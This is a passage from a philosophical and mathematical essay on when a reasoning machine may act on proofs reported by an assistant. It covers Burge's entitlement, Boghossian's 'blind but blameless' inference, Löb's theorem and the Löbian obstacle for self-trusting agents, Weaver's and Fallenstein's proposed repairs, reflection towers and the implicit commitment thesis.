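It is also unclear how much of Burge's argument applies to M. Appel and Haken tested their program before relying on it, and they could in principle have said at any moment which configuration it was working on and what it was doing with it. A neural network trained to sort maps might have an excellent record, but nobody could say that it was doing their reasoning for them. They would have its record as evidence, and they would have to judge that evidence themselves.

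Even a secure entitlement lapses when there is reason for doubt, so M must be able to recognise such a reason. If M kept accepting alerts after learning that the assistant had slipped in an extra axiom, it would be following an unconditional rule, which Burge does not defend. On his account, M need not vet the assistant in advance, but it still needs a standard for noticing trouble.

### Blind but blameless

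Boghossian doesn't think that justification always requires a reason the thinker could produce, either. If it did, nobody could be justified in using modus ponens, because applying the general truth that it is valid to a particular inference already takes modus ponens. Quine raised the same difficulty about conventions. Since reliability alone isn't enough and requiring such a reason is too demanding, Boghossian's half of his paper with Williamson proposes a third possibility, reasoning that is "blind but blameless".

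On his account, someone who is never prepared to infer Q from P and "if P then Q" does not have the concept "if". So nobody could have examined the merits of modus ponens before starting to use it, because without it they could not have had any thoughts involving "if" to examine. We can hardly blame people for skipping an investigation they could not carry out.

This proves too much as it stands, because people can build bad inferences into a concept. Boghossian imagines a theorist who thinks that water is made of some further stuff, "aqua", which is itself made of H₂O. Having this concept requires being willing to infer that whatever is water is aqua and that whatever is aqua is H₂O. But introducing a word does not give anyone the right to conclude that water is H₂O. Boghossian calls such concepts defective, because a person cannot have one and still ask whether anything fits it. By contrast,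 physicists who doubted that there were neutrinos could still understand the word "neutrino", since understanding it takes only a commitment that if anything fits the theory, neutrinos do. Boghossian's rule is to use the conditional version of a concept wherever there is one. The concept "if" has no conditional version, because one would need "if" to state the condition.

The same test applies to M's deference. Suppose the concept "certified" has two rules: from "the assistant has reported A", infer "A is certified", and from "A is certified", infer A. If M used this concept, it would defer blindly, and it could not have the concept while doubting the assistant. But M could easily use a conditional version instead, which says only that if the assistant is reliable, then whatever it reports is true. So "certified" is defective in the same way as "aqua". Boghossian's argument covers a handful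 of logical rules that a thinker could not do without, and trust in a particular assistant is not one of them.

Even for logical rules, the argument has critics. In the other half of the paper, Williamson challenges the account of what it takes to have a concept. Demont replies to Boghossian that being justified in making an inference is worthless unless one can also justify the claim that the inference is valid. Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, agree that nobody can be required to have a non-circular justification for every belief and rule, and for whatever those justifications use in turn. But they find it unsatisfactory to say that justifications must end somewhere and that basic rules are a natural place for them to end. Boghossian similarly objects to just listing the permitted rules, because something must make those rules the right ones.

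### Rules that come with the machine

M's builders gave it modus ponens as a disposition to reason by the rule, which *Knowledge of Logic* (Boghossian 2001) distinguishes from a belief that the rule always leads from truths to truths. They could just as well install another rule, under which M adds A to its list of established sentences whenever an alert arrives for A, and M would then defer without judging anything.

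This is a good objection to the claim that every machine that defers has first judged. It is weaker against the regress argument, which allowed a standard to come from outside as long as the agent applies it. M would apply this standard each time an alert arrived.

The installed rule, however, raises a problem about justification. Suppose there are two copies of M with identical code and identical assistants. The builders of one studied the assistant for a year before installing the rule, and the builders of the other tossed a coin. The copies will accept the same sentences and be right equally often, so a reliabilist should say that both are justified or neither is. Boghossian proposes that we can be entitled to reason by a rule only if the belief that the rule preserves truth can be justified, but this principle leaves open who must justify that belief, and when. If the careful builders'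 year of study counts in favour of their copy, then M's justification depends on a judgement that someone else made.

### Standards that vouch for themselves

If M can examine its own rules, it can do so only by using those rules. A familiar defence of modus ponens appeals to the truth table for "if", which shows that Q is true whenever P and "if P then Q" are both true, but applying the table to a particular case requires modus ponens again. Boghossian calls such an argument rule-circular, in contrast to a grossly circular one, which includes its conclusion among its premises. A grossly circular argument can support any claim, whereas a rule-circular one may fail because there may be no acceptable premises from which the rule leads to its own endorsement. Still, a rule-circular defence of modus ponens will not persuade a sceptic, who will object to the step that uses it.

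Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom" makes a similar argument about induction and the preference for simpler explanations. Someone who asks whether to trust these methods can only answer with the mind they have, which already uses them. Yudkowsky thinks they should use their whole mind anyway, since the alternative is to reason with nothing. But the essay also describes minds that expect whatever has happened often to stop happening. If asked why it keeps using a method that has always failed, such a mind can answer that the past failures are evidence the method will work next time.

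Boghossian's name for this problem is "bad company", and one of his examples is a rule that permits anybody to infer "all snow is white" from any sentence at all. The rule is absurd, but someone who already reasons by it can defend it. Suppose P. Then, by the rule, all snow is white. So if P, then all snow is white. As P could be any sentence, the rule never leads from a truth to a falsehood. M can do exactly the same with its installed rule:

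1. Suppose the assistant reports A.
2. By the installed rule, A.
3. So if the assistant reports A, then A.

This works for every sentence A, so M can conclude that its assistant is never wrong. M could use the same reasoning to reach that conclusion about an assistant that picked sentences at random. Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic Circularity and Non-Inferential Justification*, raises a similar worry about arguments whose premises are justified only if the conclusion is true. Such arguments can become indiscriminate when it is too easy to be justified in believing their premises.

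Some rules fail the self-test. If the assistant reports that many of its reports are false, M's rule of believing whatever the assistant reports requires M to believe that the rule is a bad one. Although a failure is informative, M learns very little when a rule passes, and least when the rule is as accommodating as this one.

### When deferring beats checking by hand

None of this makes it wise for M, or anybody else, to check everything personally. Suppose, with invented figures, that a human engineer has to decide which of 10,000 proofs about a chemical plant to accept, and that 200 of them are faulty. Working by hand, the engineer accepts 5 per cent of the faulty proofs and rejects 3 per cent of the sound ones. A checking program makes each kind of mistake 0.1 per cent of the time.

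| Expected result (invented figures) | Engineer by hand | Checking program |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty proofs accepted, out of 200 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Sound proofs rejected, out of 9,800 | 294 | 9.8 |
| Faulty proofs among those accepted | about 1 in 950 | about 1 in 49,000 |

Given these figures, the engineer should defer to the program. Checking the proofs by hand and trusting that result over the program's would make the plant more dangerous, even if it felt conscientious.

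Producing these figures takes judgment, though. Suppose a test team planted faults in 20,000 proofs and the program accepted 20 of them. The engineer checked 400 of the same proofs and also accepted 20. To measure how often each rejected sound proofs, the team used proofs that three mathematicians had passed. The team had to decide what counts as a fault and whether planted faults resemble those that occur in practice. It also trusted the mathematicians, who checked the proofs by hand, the method with the worse results in the table. The engineer who reads the team's report then has to judge whether the program now on the computer is the version the team tested.

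The result could reverse if the planted faults don't represent the real ones. Suppose that 50 of the 200 real faults are of a kind nobody thought to plant, and that the program misses all 50 while the engineer still catches 95 per cent of the 200. The program now accepts about 50 faulty proofs and the engineer accepts 10. The program still makes fewer mistakes in total, about 60 against 304, because it rejects far fewer sound proofs. Whether to defer now depends on how much worse it is to accept a faulty proof than to reject a sound one, which the error rates don't show.

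### Delegation or justification?

Suppose this engineer has a colleague who uses the same program only because it was already on the computer, and who has never seen the test report and has no opinion about the program. If the original figures are right, the two engineers accept the same proofs and are equally safe in doing so. A reliabilist will say that both are justified. Someone who sides with Boghossian about Norman may say that only the engineer who read the report is. On Burge's view, the answer depends on whether the program counts as a rational source or as doing the engineers' own reasoning for them.

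All sides in this dispute would let both engineers keep delegating the search for proofs and the checking of them, and all can agree that people who delegate may end up with more true beliefs. They disagree about what makes a belief justified. Reliabilists think it depends on whether the belief was formed in a way that tends to produce truth, which an outsider can establish. Their opponents think it depends on whether the believer was being responsible in holding the belief, given how things look to the believer.

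The objections show that the first premise of the regress argument is not a condition on all justified belief, unless one rejects reliabilism and Burge's entitlement outright. But the premise was about agents that rely on a process for a reason, and such agents often have to choose. "Use the reliable one" is correct advice for the colleague picking between two programs, but it doesn't help if the colleague can't tell which one is reliable. A default right to trust both doesn't help either when they disagree. Likewise, when the alert arrives, M has to choose between acting on it and fetching the proof to check it.

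## Why can an agent not simply act on a proof found by a reasoner like itself?

M cannot get from □A to A, however reliable its assistant is, because of a theorem about PA itself. This holds even though M should be better placed than most agents to defer for a reason it can state and defend. It knows its assistant's program, so it can prove □A when the alert arrives, and it needs neither Burge's entitlement nor a record of past successes.

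Yudkowsky and Herreshoff raised the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a draft released in June 2013 by their research institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The draft is about agents that approve the construction of other agents very similar to themselves. According to MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013), the most straightforward way to formalise such agents produces a "Gödelian difficulty", the Löbian obstacle. M's trouble with its assistant is a simple case of this obstacle, known as the problem of naturalistic trust. An agent should be able to rely on a reasoner in its environment that it knows to reason correctly, just as it relies on itself. But according to *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, the agent treats proofs checked inside its own head differently from proofs checked anywhere else.

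### What PA can prove about its own proofs

The obstacle comes from three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions. Here A → B means "if A, then B".

- **D1:** If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- **D2:** PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **D3:** PA proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because a proof of A has a code number, and PA can prove by calculation that this number codes a proof of A. D2 holds because a proof of A → B and a proof of A can be joined and extended with the line B, which follows by modus ponens, to give a proof of B, and PA can prove that this always works. D3 holds because the argument for D1 can be carried out within PA, although writing it out is laborious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the logician Martin Hugo Löb formulated these conditions by modifying more complicated ones that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays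 had introduced in 1939.

D1 applies only once there is a proof of A. It lets M go from that proof to □A, but M needs to infer A from □A. D1 is easy to misread as the claim that PA proves A → □A. That formula would mean that every truth about numbers has a proof, and PA does not prove it in general.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel had constructed a sentence that is equivalent, in PA, to the statement that it has no proof. Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence that is equivalent to the statement that it does have a proof. Such a sentence is true if PA proves it and false if PA does not, so either answer looks possible. Löb settled the question in 1955 by proving the more general result that if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

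The proof uses a sentence L for which PA proves that L is equivalent to □L → A. In words, L amounts to "if L has a proof, then A". The diagonal lemma, the same technique that gave Gödel his sentence, supplies an L like this for any A. Now suppose that PA proves □A → A. Then PA proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → A), from the equivalence that defines L.
2. □(L → (□L → A)), from line 1 by D1.
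3. □L → □(□L → A), from line 2 by D2.
4. □L → (□□L → □A), from line 3 by D2 again.
5. □L → □□L, by D3.
6. □L → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □A → A, which is what we supposed.
8. □L → A, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, because line 8 is equivalent to L.
10. □L, from line 9 by D1.
11. A, from lines 8 and 10.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for every sentence A, including false ones. They show that if L has a proof, so does A. Line 7 goes from "A has a proof" to "A", and the remaining lines follow quickly.

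Suppose the plant's controller has a flaw nobody knows about, so that A, the sentence about the valves, is false. If M could prove even the seemingly harmless statement that A is true *if* it has a proof, the eleven lines would convert that proof into a proof of A, and M would switch on a dangerous controller. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) makes the same point using a famous mathematical conjecture in place of the valves. PA proves □A → A only when it also proves A, so if PA is sound, it never proves □A → A for a false A. M can therefore prove the statement it needs to act on the alert only when it could also prove A without the alert.

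Löb's theorem settles Henkin's question. If PA proves that H is equivalent to □H, then it proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem it proves H, and H is therefore true.

Arbital's *Löb's theorem* shows that Gödel's second theorem follows just as quickly. Let Con be the statement that 0 = 1 has no proof in PA, which is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If PA proved Con, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent PA therefore does not prove Con.

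M's builders could not avoid this problem by giving M and its assistant a stronger logic, because the problem arises from the two sharing the same logic. The proof used nothing about PA except D1, D2, D3 and the existence of L, and standard set theory has all of these, as does any other formal system that contains PA. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the theorem also holds if □ stands for knowledge instead of provability, as long as it satisfies suitable conditions.

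### Where the proof needs an actual proof

Löb's theorem is easy to mistake for a much stronger claim, as a puzzle in Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* illustrates. By the deduction theorem, a standard result in logic, anyone who can prove F by assuming H can prove H → F without that assumption. Löb's theorem seems to get from □A → A to A, so PA should apparently prove (□A → A) → A.

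But if A has no proof, then □A is false, and □A → A is true because its "if" part is false. The supposed theorem then yields A. Every sentence without a proof would therefore be true, including 2 = 1, which presumably has no proof.

The mistake is at line 10. If we add □A → A to PA as an assumption, the argument works through line 9, so PA *with the assumption* proves L. But □L means that PA alone proves L, which we haven't shown. D1 therefore doesn't apply, the argument stops, and we can't use the deduction theorem. Adding two boxes gives the nearest correct statement, □(□A → A) → □A, which Löb showed that PA proves.

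M's builders could add □A → A to M's logic as an axiom. This is safe if PA is sound, and it would let M use alerts from an assistant that reasons in plain PA. But M's logic would then be stronger than the assistant's, so M would no longer be relying on a reasoner like itself. If the builders gave the assistant the new axiom too, an alert would show only that A has a proof in the enlarged system, and M would again be unable to conclude A from that. Adding another axiom of the same kind would only repeat the problem.

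### Letting □A license the action

Weaver considers a simpler repair, which leaves M's logic alone and changes when M may act. Whenever proving A would allow M to take an action, proving □A allows it too. When the alert arrives, M proves □A and switches on the controller without needing to infer A.

The same change deals with the problem Weaver calls reflective trust, in which M has itself proved □A but the proof of A is too long ever to write out. Since □A is now enough, M no longer needs to write out that proof.

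The repair also works when the assistant supplies only part of an argument. Suppose the assistant proves a lemma B about the controller's timing, and M can prove B → A itself.

1. M proves B → A, so by D1 it can prove □(B → A).
2. The assistant reports B, so M can prove □B.
3. By D2, M can prove □A.
4. □A licenses the action.

*Naturalistic trust among AIs* describes a more permissive version, in which □□A, □□□A and so on also count as licences. M could then use a report from an assistant that had established only □B. M would know □□B and could derive □□A by the same reasoning.

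If PA is sound, the repair hardly changes M's standard. Everything M proves is then true, so whenever it proves □A, there is a PA proof of A that M could in principle have found. The repair only lets M act sooner on conditions it might eventually have proved anyway. But it relies on more than PA's consistency. The earlier example, PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent, is a consistent but unsound system. Under the old rule, a machine using it could prove some false licensing conditions but not every sentence. However, the system proves that PA derives 0 = 1 and that it can itself derive anything PA can. It therefore proves that it can derive every sentence, so under the new rule the machine would have a licence for every action.

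So the repair is a good idea only if M's logic is sound, or at least never proves that a proof exists when none does. M cannot establish that in general, so its builders have to believe it when they write the rule.

Weaver shows that a cruder rule fails, one that ignores the boxes altogether when deciding what M may do. Under this rule, a sentence would also count as a licence if removing its boxes turned it into a licensing condition. PA proves □Con → □(0 = 1), which is Gödel's second theorem written as a sentence about numbers: if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction. Removing the two boxes gives Con → 0 = 1, which amounts to "PA is inconsistent". If M had orders to shut the plant down on proving that PA is inconsistent, this valid theorem would make it do so at once.

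### When every case is provable

Licensing conditions often cover infinitely many cases. Let A(n) be the statement that the controller does not open both valves within its first n steps, and suppose that M may act once it has proved "for every n, A(n)".

M might be able to prove A(0), A(1), A(2) and each later case separately without being able to prove the general statement, and this is not paradoxical. Weaver compares it to the claim that the first n digits of π contain no run of a hundred 9s. Anyone can check the claim for a given n by calculating the digits, but if it holds for every n, there may be no single reason why.

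In the puzzling case, M knows that it could prove every A(n), because it has proved "for every n, □A(n)". If M could see that PA's theorems are true, it would conclude that every A(n) is true and switch on the controller. It can't, and the repaired licence does not help. That licence applies to □(for every n, A(n)), where one proof covers all the cases. M has shown only that each case has its own proof, and those proofs could get longer without limit.

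Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a better formal system could close this gap. They wanted one that proves "for every n, A(n)" whenever it proves "for every n, □A(n)". Weaver calls this property reflective coherence, and the corresponding problem for M reflectively coherent trust. He shows that no consistent formal system containing PA has the property. The argument, part of which he credits to a 1962 paper by the logician Solomon Feferman, chooses a particular A(n):

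1. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1".
2. Take any number n. Either it codes a proof of 0 = 1 or it does not.
3. If it does not, a finite calculation confirms this, and the calculation can be written out as a proof of A(n). So □A(n).
4. If it does, then 0 = 1 has a proof. Everything follows from a contradiction, so A(n) has a proof as well. So again □A(n).
5. Therefore, for every n, □A(n).
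6. A reflectively coherent system would go on to prove "for every n, A(n)".
7. But "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1" is Con, and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent system does not prove it.

Steps 2 to 5 can be carried out inside the system, for its own proofs. The argument doesn't assume that the system is consistent, because step 4 covers the possibility that it isn't.

This is a worse problem for M than having too little time. With □A, a proof of A existed, even if M could never finish writing it. Here the general statement may have no proof at all, and some systems even prove its negation. The system with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent proves, by the argument above, that each A(n) about its own proofs is provable. It also proves that one of them is false, because it proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1.

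Weaver nevertheless thinks it reasonable to expect M to act when it has proved "for every n, □A(n)". That seems right to anyone who believes PA is sound, since the general statement must then be true. But a machine that acted on such a proof would sometimes act when PA cannot prove its original licensing condition. Its builders would have let it go beyond its logic, whereas the simple repair only saved it some work.

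### When M knows that A is either true or provable

Weaver's last case, disjunctive trust, came from a suggestion by Cameron Freer. Suppose that A, □A, □□A and so on all license the action, and that M proves "A or □A". M should be free to act whichever of the two is true, but it does not know which one is, and "A or □A" is not one of the statements that license the action.

PA provides an example. Either PA is consistent, or it proves every sentence, including Con. So PA proves "Con or □Con". If PA is sound, it does not prove Con, and it does not prove □Con either, because □Con is false. Adding more boxes makes no difference. A machine with permission to act on Con would have established that one of two sufficient conditions holds, but it would still have to wait.

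The builders could put "A or □A" on the list by hand, but M might then prove "A or □(A or □A)", or some other combination they had not foreseen. M cannot reason from the list in general the way a person can, by going through the two possibilities and seeing that A is true in both.

That suggests giving M a truth predicate. M could then reason that PA's theorems are true, that A is therefore true if it is provable, and that A is true in either case. But as Weaver points out, a truth predicate that applies to all sentences, including those that contain it, leads to contradictions. A restricted one covers only proofs in the original system. M may prove that it could prove A using the truth predicate, and the restricted version doesn't cover such proofs. By Löb's theorem, no consistent extension of M's logic allows M to infer A from "A is provable in the extended logic" for every A. Weaver's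 solution replaces truth with a weaker notion, warranted assertibility, and lets M act when it can prove that a licensing condition is assertible.

### The thesis advisors

Benja Fallenstein wrote *Naturalistic trust among AIs* to explain why there should be some limits on when a reasoner can accept what an identical reasoner has established, even though the mathematics may seem too strict.

In Fallenstein's parable, a young mathematician mentions a surprising theorem. When asked for the proof, she says she heard the theorem from her thesis advisor. She has made sure that her advisor uses the same system of reasoning as she does and never states a theorem without checking the proof, so she feels bound to accept it. She even knows her advisor's proof, which is that the advisor heard the theorem from her own advisor. The parable's world has no beginning, and the chain of advisors goes back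 forever. Each advisor checked that the one before used the same system. When someone points out that nobody has ever proved the theorem, the mathematician objects that infinitely many people have, each in a slightly different way.

Each advisor in the chain has verified the previous advisor's method and accepts a report from a source as careful as they are, so none of them has broken a rule that the others accept. The theorem could still be false, because they all cite a proof that none of them has.

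Fallenstein concludes that something must decrease from each advisor to the one before, so that the chain has to reach a reasoner who proved the theorem directly. One candidate is the strength of the logic. If each reasoner accepts only reports from reasoners with a weaker system, the chain should end, although Fallenstein offers this as an intuition, not a finished proof. This is unattractive for M, because its assistant would need a weaker logic than M's.

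The number of boxes in the simple repair is a better candidate. Let □ⁿA be A with n boxes in front of it, and suppose that M may act on □ⁿA for any particular n. M comes across two theorem provers. The first displays A and a number n when it has proved □ⁿA. If it displays A and 1,584, M can prove A with 1,585 boxes, so it may act. A prover that copied this result from another machine would have to display a higher number than that machine did. The numbers therefore fall at every step back along the chain, and within 1,585 steps there is a machine that proved A itself. All the machines can use PA, so none of them needs a weaker logic.

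The second prover works the same way but hides the number. When it displays A, M can prove only that □ⁿA holds for some n. This is like "A or □A" with infinitely many alternatives, and M has no licence to act on it. Fallenstein and Yudkowsky both saw this as a sign that M still does not trust a reasoner like itself. Yet with the number hidden, M cannot rule out, within its logic, that it has joined a chain like the mathematician's.

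Suppose the builders respond by adding the sentence T, "for some n, □ⁿA", to the licences. A prover with the same generous standard will now display A as soon as it has proved T, so M learns □T from the display. To act, M needs T, so it needs □T → T, the same kind of step it was missing for A. If PA proved □T → T for every A, then by Löb's theorem it would prove T for every A, including 0 = 1.

A rule could try to cover A, □A, □□A and all the rest at once by referring to itself. Suppose an action is *approved* if A is true or if PA proves that the action is approved. If P is the sentence saying that the action is approved, then P is equivalent to "A or □P". PA therefore proves □P → P, since □P is one of the two alternatives. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, whatever A is, without having to establish A. The rule therefore approves every action, including switching on a controller that is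 certain to open both valves.

Fallenstein expects Yudkowsky to reply that infinite chains need infinite worlds, which cause plenty of other problems. Fallenstein agrees that the real world is probably finite. But PA can describe infinite chains, and a logic that would go wrong in an infinite world is likely to go wrong in ours. One example is PA*, which is PA with an axiom "if PA* proves A, then A" for every sentence A. PA* would be an ideal logic for M and its assistant if it were consistent, but Löb's theorem shows that it proves everything. Fallenstein argues that one could discover this without knowing the theorem, by imagining an endless line of advisors who all use PA* and pass on the claim that 0 = 1, and then translating the story into a formal proof.

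The example of the approved action answers the objection about infinite worlds more directly, since it involves no chain of machines, only one sentence and a proof of about a dozen lines.​

### Checking one proof at a time

M can still use its assistant's work if the assistant hands over the proof. Suppose the assistant sends a text with code number p. For any particular p, PA proves "if p codes a proof of A, then A". If p does code a proof of A, then PA proves A by that same proof, and the statement follows. If it does not, PA can show this by calculation, and the statement holds because its "if" part is false.

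For any single text p, whoever wrote it, M can therefore prove "if p codes a proof of A, then A". But unless M can already prove A, it cannot prove this for every p at once, because the general statement is equivalent to □A → A. This is the same gap as in the valve example. PA proves each case, and also proves that each case is provable, but it does not prove the generalisation.

Proving that a single text can be trusted saves M no work, since repeating the proof takes about as many steps as the proof has. For any fixed limit on length, PA proves that if A has a proof with at most that many symbols, then A. This can be done in far fewer steps than going through every string up to the limit, but the work still grows with the limit, and no single limit covers every proof that the assistant might find. *Working through a small tiling result*, a later online essay, suggests that many attempts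 at self-trust go wrong by looking for a proof of fixed length that all future proofs, however long, are trustworthy.

Löb's theorem also constrains reasoners with limited time. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* proves a version for proofs of limited length. Roughly, it concerns a series of statements p(k), one for each number k, and a length limit that grows fast enough with k. If PA can show in one general argument that any proof of p(k) within the limit would make p(k) true, then it can prove p(k) for every sufficiently large k. An easily proved general guarantee for short proofs would therefore be as dangerous as one for all proofs.

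M's builders can still make rechecking less of a burden. A commenter on Fallenstein's essay suggested that any chain of trust should be able to produce the proof on demand, and that somebody should ask for it every so many steps. Those who had checked the proof would then serve as authorities for the rest. M's assistant would therefore store every proof it announces. M could act on most alerts under the repaired licence and fetch the proof when a mistake would be especially serious. The policy fails only where there is no proof to fetch, either because it is too long to write down or because M has established that every case is provable but PA has no single proof that covers them all.

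## Can an agent trust its own logic without proving it sound?

M's builders, like nearly all mathematicians, believe that PA is sound. Löb's theorem prevents M from proving this, but people act on many things they haven't proved, so the builders might give M the belief without a proof. However, it is hard to find a form of the belief that M can use when an alert arrives and that doesn't make M's logic inconsistent.

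### Soundness as a new axiom

The most direct way is to add the soundness schema for PA to M's axioms. Call PA T(0), and let □₀A mean that A has a proof in T(0). The enlarged system, T(1), is T(0) plus "if □₀A, then A" for every sentence A. If M reasons in T(1), it can use every alert from an assistant that reasons in T(0). It can also act on "A or □₀A", because A follows either way.

M needs even less for the valves. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) describes PA plus the axiom Con as the natural first step beyond PA. Con amounts to soundness for sentences of the form "every number passes this test", where a calculation can settle whether any given number passes. "The controller never opens both valves at once" is such a sentence, since M could test any given step by simulating the controller. With Con as an axiom, M can reason as follows.

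1. The alert gives □₀A.
2. Suppose A is false. Then the controller opens both valves at some step.
3. A calculation confirms this, so PA proves "not A".
4. PA then proves both A and "not A", which contradicts Con.
5. So A is true.

Con would not help if A said that some program eventually stops, because no calculation refutes that claim when it is false.

M also had trouble when it could prove only that every case A(n) has its own proof. To conclude that every A(n) is true, M may need a stronger schema called uniform reflection, which includes, for each formula A(n), the statement "for every n, if □₀A(n), then A(n)". Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, notes that over PA this schema is equivalent to allowing the step from "for every n, □₀A(n)" to "for every n, A(n)". With uniform reflection, M could take that step for its assistant's proofs, although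 no consistent system containing PA can always take it for its own.

If the assistant reasons in T(1) too, its alerts establish only that A has a proof in T(1), written □₁A, and M again cannot infer A. The builders could move M to T(2), which is T(1) plus "if □₁A, then A" for every A. In general, T(n+1) is T(n) plus the soundness schema for T(n). Each system in this tower proves that all the systems below it are sound, but none proves its own soundness unless it is inconsistent. Halbach gives a short argument for this that assumes less than Löb's theorem does. Suppose a system proves "if □A, then A" for every A, where □ refers to its own proofs, and let G be Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to "G has no proof in this system".

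1. If □G, then G, by the soundness schema.
2. If □G, then not G, because G is equivalent to "not □G".
3. So not □G.
4. So G, by the same equivalence.
5. Lines 1 to 4 are a proof of G, so □G, which contradicts line 3.

M could also combine all the finite levels into one system, T(ω). Any proof in T(ω) uses finitely many axioms, so it is also a proof in some T(n). T(ω) proves that each T(n) is sound, but it cannot combine these separate results into a proof that T(ω) itself is sound, so M would need another level, T(ω+1).

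Alan Turing described such sequences in 1939, and Solomon Feferman later developed the theory of them. The levels above the finite ones are numbered by ordinals, which continue counting past infinity. The usual restriction is that M may climb to a level only after proving, at a lower level, that the ordering used to number it contains no infinite descent. Halbach says that, starting from PA, the process reaches at least every level below an ordinal called ε₀. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) says that a sequence built along Feferman's lines stops giving new theorems at a much larger ordinal, Γ₀. M would gain many theorems on the way up, but it would not be able to prove the soundness of the system it was using at any level.

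### Does accepting PA already commit M to its soundness?

The axioms that T(1) adds do not follow from PA, so M seems to change its standard of reasoning when it adopts them. Many logicians would say that M only makes explicit a standard it already had. Feferman described the larger systems as ones "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". The philosopher Walter Dean, who criticizes this idea, named it the implicit commitment thesis. According to this thesis, anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory is thereby committed to further statements that the axioms do not prove.

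*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (Łełyk and Nicolai, 2023) derives such a commitment from two principles that look weak. First, two lists of axioms carry the same commitments if a simple procedure can turn proofs from either list into proofs from the other. Second, if a very weak theory can prove that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all axioms, then "for every n, A(n)" is among the commitments. A simplified version of the argument follows.

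1. For each particular text p, PA proves "if p codes a proof of A, then A".
2. Add all of these statements to PA as axioms. PA proved them already, so by the first principle the commitments stay the same.
3. By the second principle, "for every p, if p codes a proof of A, then A" is now a commitment.
4. This is equivalent to "if □A, then A".

The first line of the argument is the same fact that let M check proofs one at a time. Gödel noticed this fact in 1938, according to *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025), but his work on it was not published until 1995. The same argument with A(n) in place of A gives uniform reflection, and Łełyk and Nicolai repeat the argument to justify the higher levels of the tower.

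They also show that someone can accept either principle alone without going beyond PA. The second is the contentious one here, because it goes from a separate axiom for each case to a statement about all cases. A mathematician who sees why every case is an axiom would naturally take that step, but M's logic doesn't allow it, so the argument gives M no reason to accept the conclusion.

*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) argues instead from mathematical certainty, meaning the absence of mathematical grounds for doubt. Somebody who doubted "if □A, then A" would need a plausible scenario in which A follows from the axioms but fails. One of the axioms would also have to fail in that scenario, and a person who is certain of the axioms sees no plausible way for that to happen. Brauer requires that the person be able to recognise the axioms described inside □ as the ones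 they accept. This argument seems right for people who are certain of PA and understand what a proof is. It would not apply to an M that follows the axioms without any view of how certain they are.

Dean objects that someone's reasons for accepting a theory may support that theory and nothing stronger. One of his examples is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA has a privileged place in our knowledge of arithmetic. Someone whose reasons support only PA would go beyond them by committing to Con(PA). Brauer concedes that Isaacson's view defeats the thesis in its most general form, but defends a slightly weaker version. Nicolai and Piazza (2019), in *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core*, accommodate both sides by dividing the commitments into a fixed core and a variable part, which may or may not include soundness.

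Halbach himself suspects that "implicit commitment is a delusion". On this account, people who accept PA also assume a structure that it describes, or a theory of truth for its sentences. They then construct an informal soundness proof, reasoning that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, so every theorem is true. Afterwards they forget that the proof used assumptions about truth that PA does not contain.

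Adding a soundness schema to a system is also dangerous in practice, because it can make the system inconsistent. PA plus "PA is inconsistent" proves that it can derive 0 = 1, so adding its own soundness schema immediately produces a contradiction. Few people would accept that system, so Halbach looks for more reasonable ones that also become inconsistent when their soundness is added. One of these systems adds to PA a predicate "true" that applies even to sentences containing that predicate. A sentence "not A" is true exactly when A is not, "A and B" is true exactly when both parts are, and a general statement is true exactly when all its cases are.

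This system proves nothing new about numbers. Suppose we add the axiom that everything it proves is true, then the same axiom for the enlarged system, and so on. After any finite number of rounds, the system still proves only true statements of arithmetic. But the system that combines all the finite rounds proves every case of some general statement and also proves that some case fails. One more round makes it inconsistent. Another of Halbach's examples, which resembles Fallenstein's endless line of thesis advisors, has infinitely many truth predicates, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each applies only to sentences whose truth predicates have higher numbers. This system also proves only true statements of arithmetic, but adding uniform reflection for it makes it inconsistent.

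Halbach allows that one could call both starting systems unreasonable, but asks what makes a system unreasonable. The examples mean that M's next step up the tower may be unsafe even if every earlier step was safe. Whether it is safe depends on where M started and how it numbers the levels, and M's builders have to judge both.

### A belief held outside the logic

Morgan Rogers argues in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* that M already relies on PA's soundness when it acts on its own proofs, so it can accept the assistant's proofs too. Rogers keeps this belief in soundness out of the axioms. Formulas have no meaning until a "semantic map" connects them with things in the agent's environment. Soundness is a claim about the logic and the map together, so inspecting symbols cannot establish it. Rogers gives the example of a chess program that does not know about castling, which can make flawless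 deductions and still reach wrong conclusions about the game. Likewise, if M's symbol for the first valve referred to a third one, M could prove A in PA and still flood the plant.

According to Rogers, M should believe its logic is sound without being certain of it, test that belief against the world, and revise the logic or the map when a conclusion turns out false.

A commenter asked what M would do differently. If the belief enters M's reasoning, it works as an axiom, and M is on the first level of the tower. M can then trust reasoners that use PA, but not one that shares its belief about PA. If the belief never enters M's reasoning, M behaves as before, and the theorems about M still apply. The commenter asked for an agent design that avoids both outcomes.

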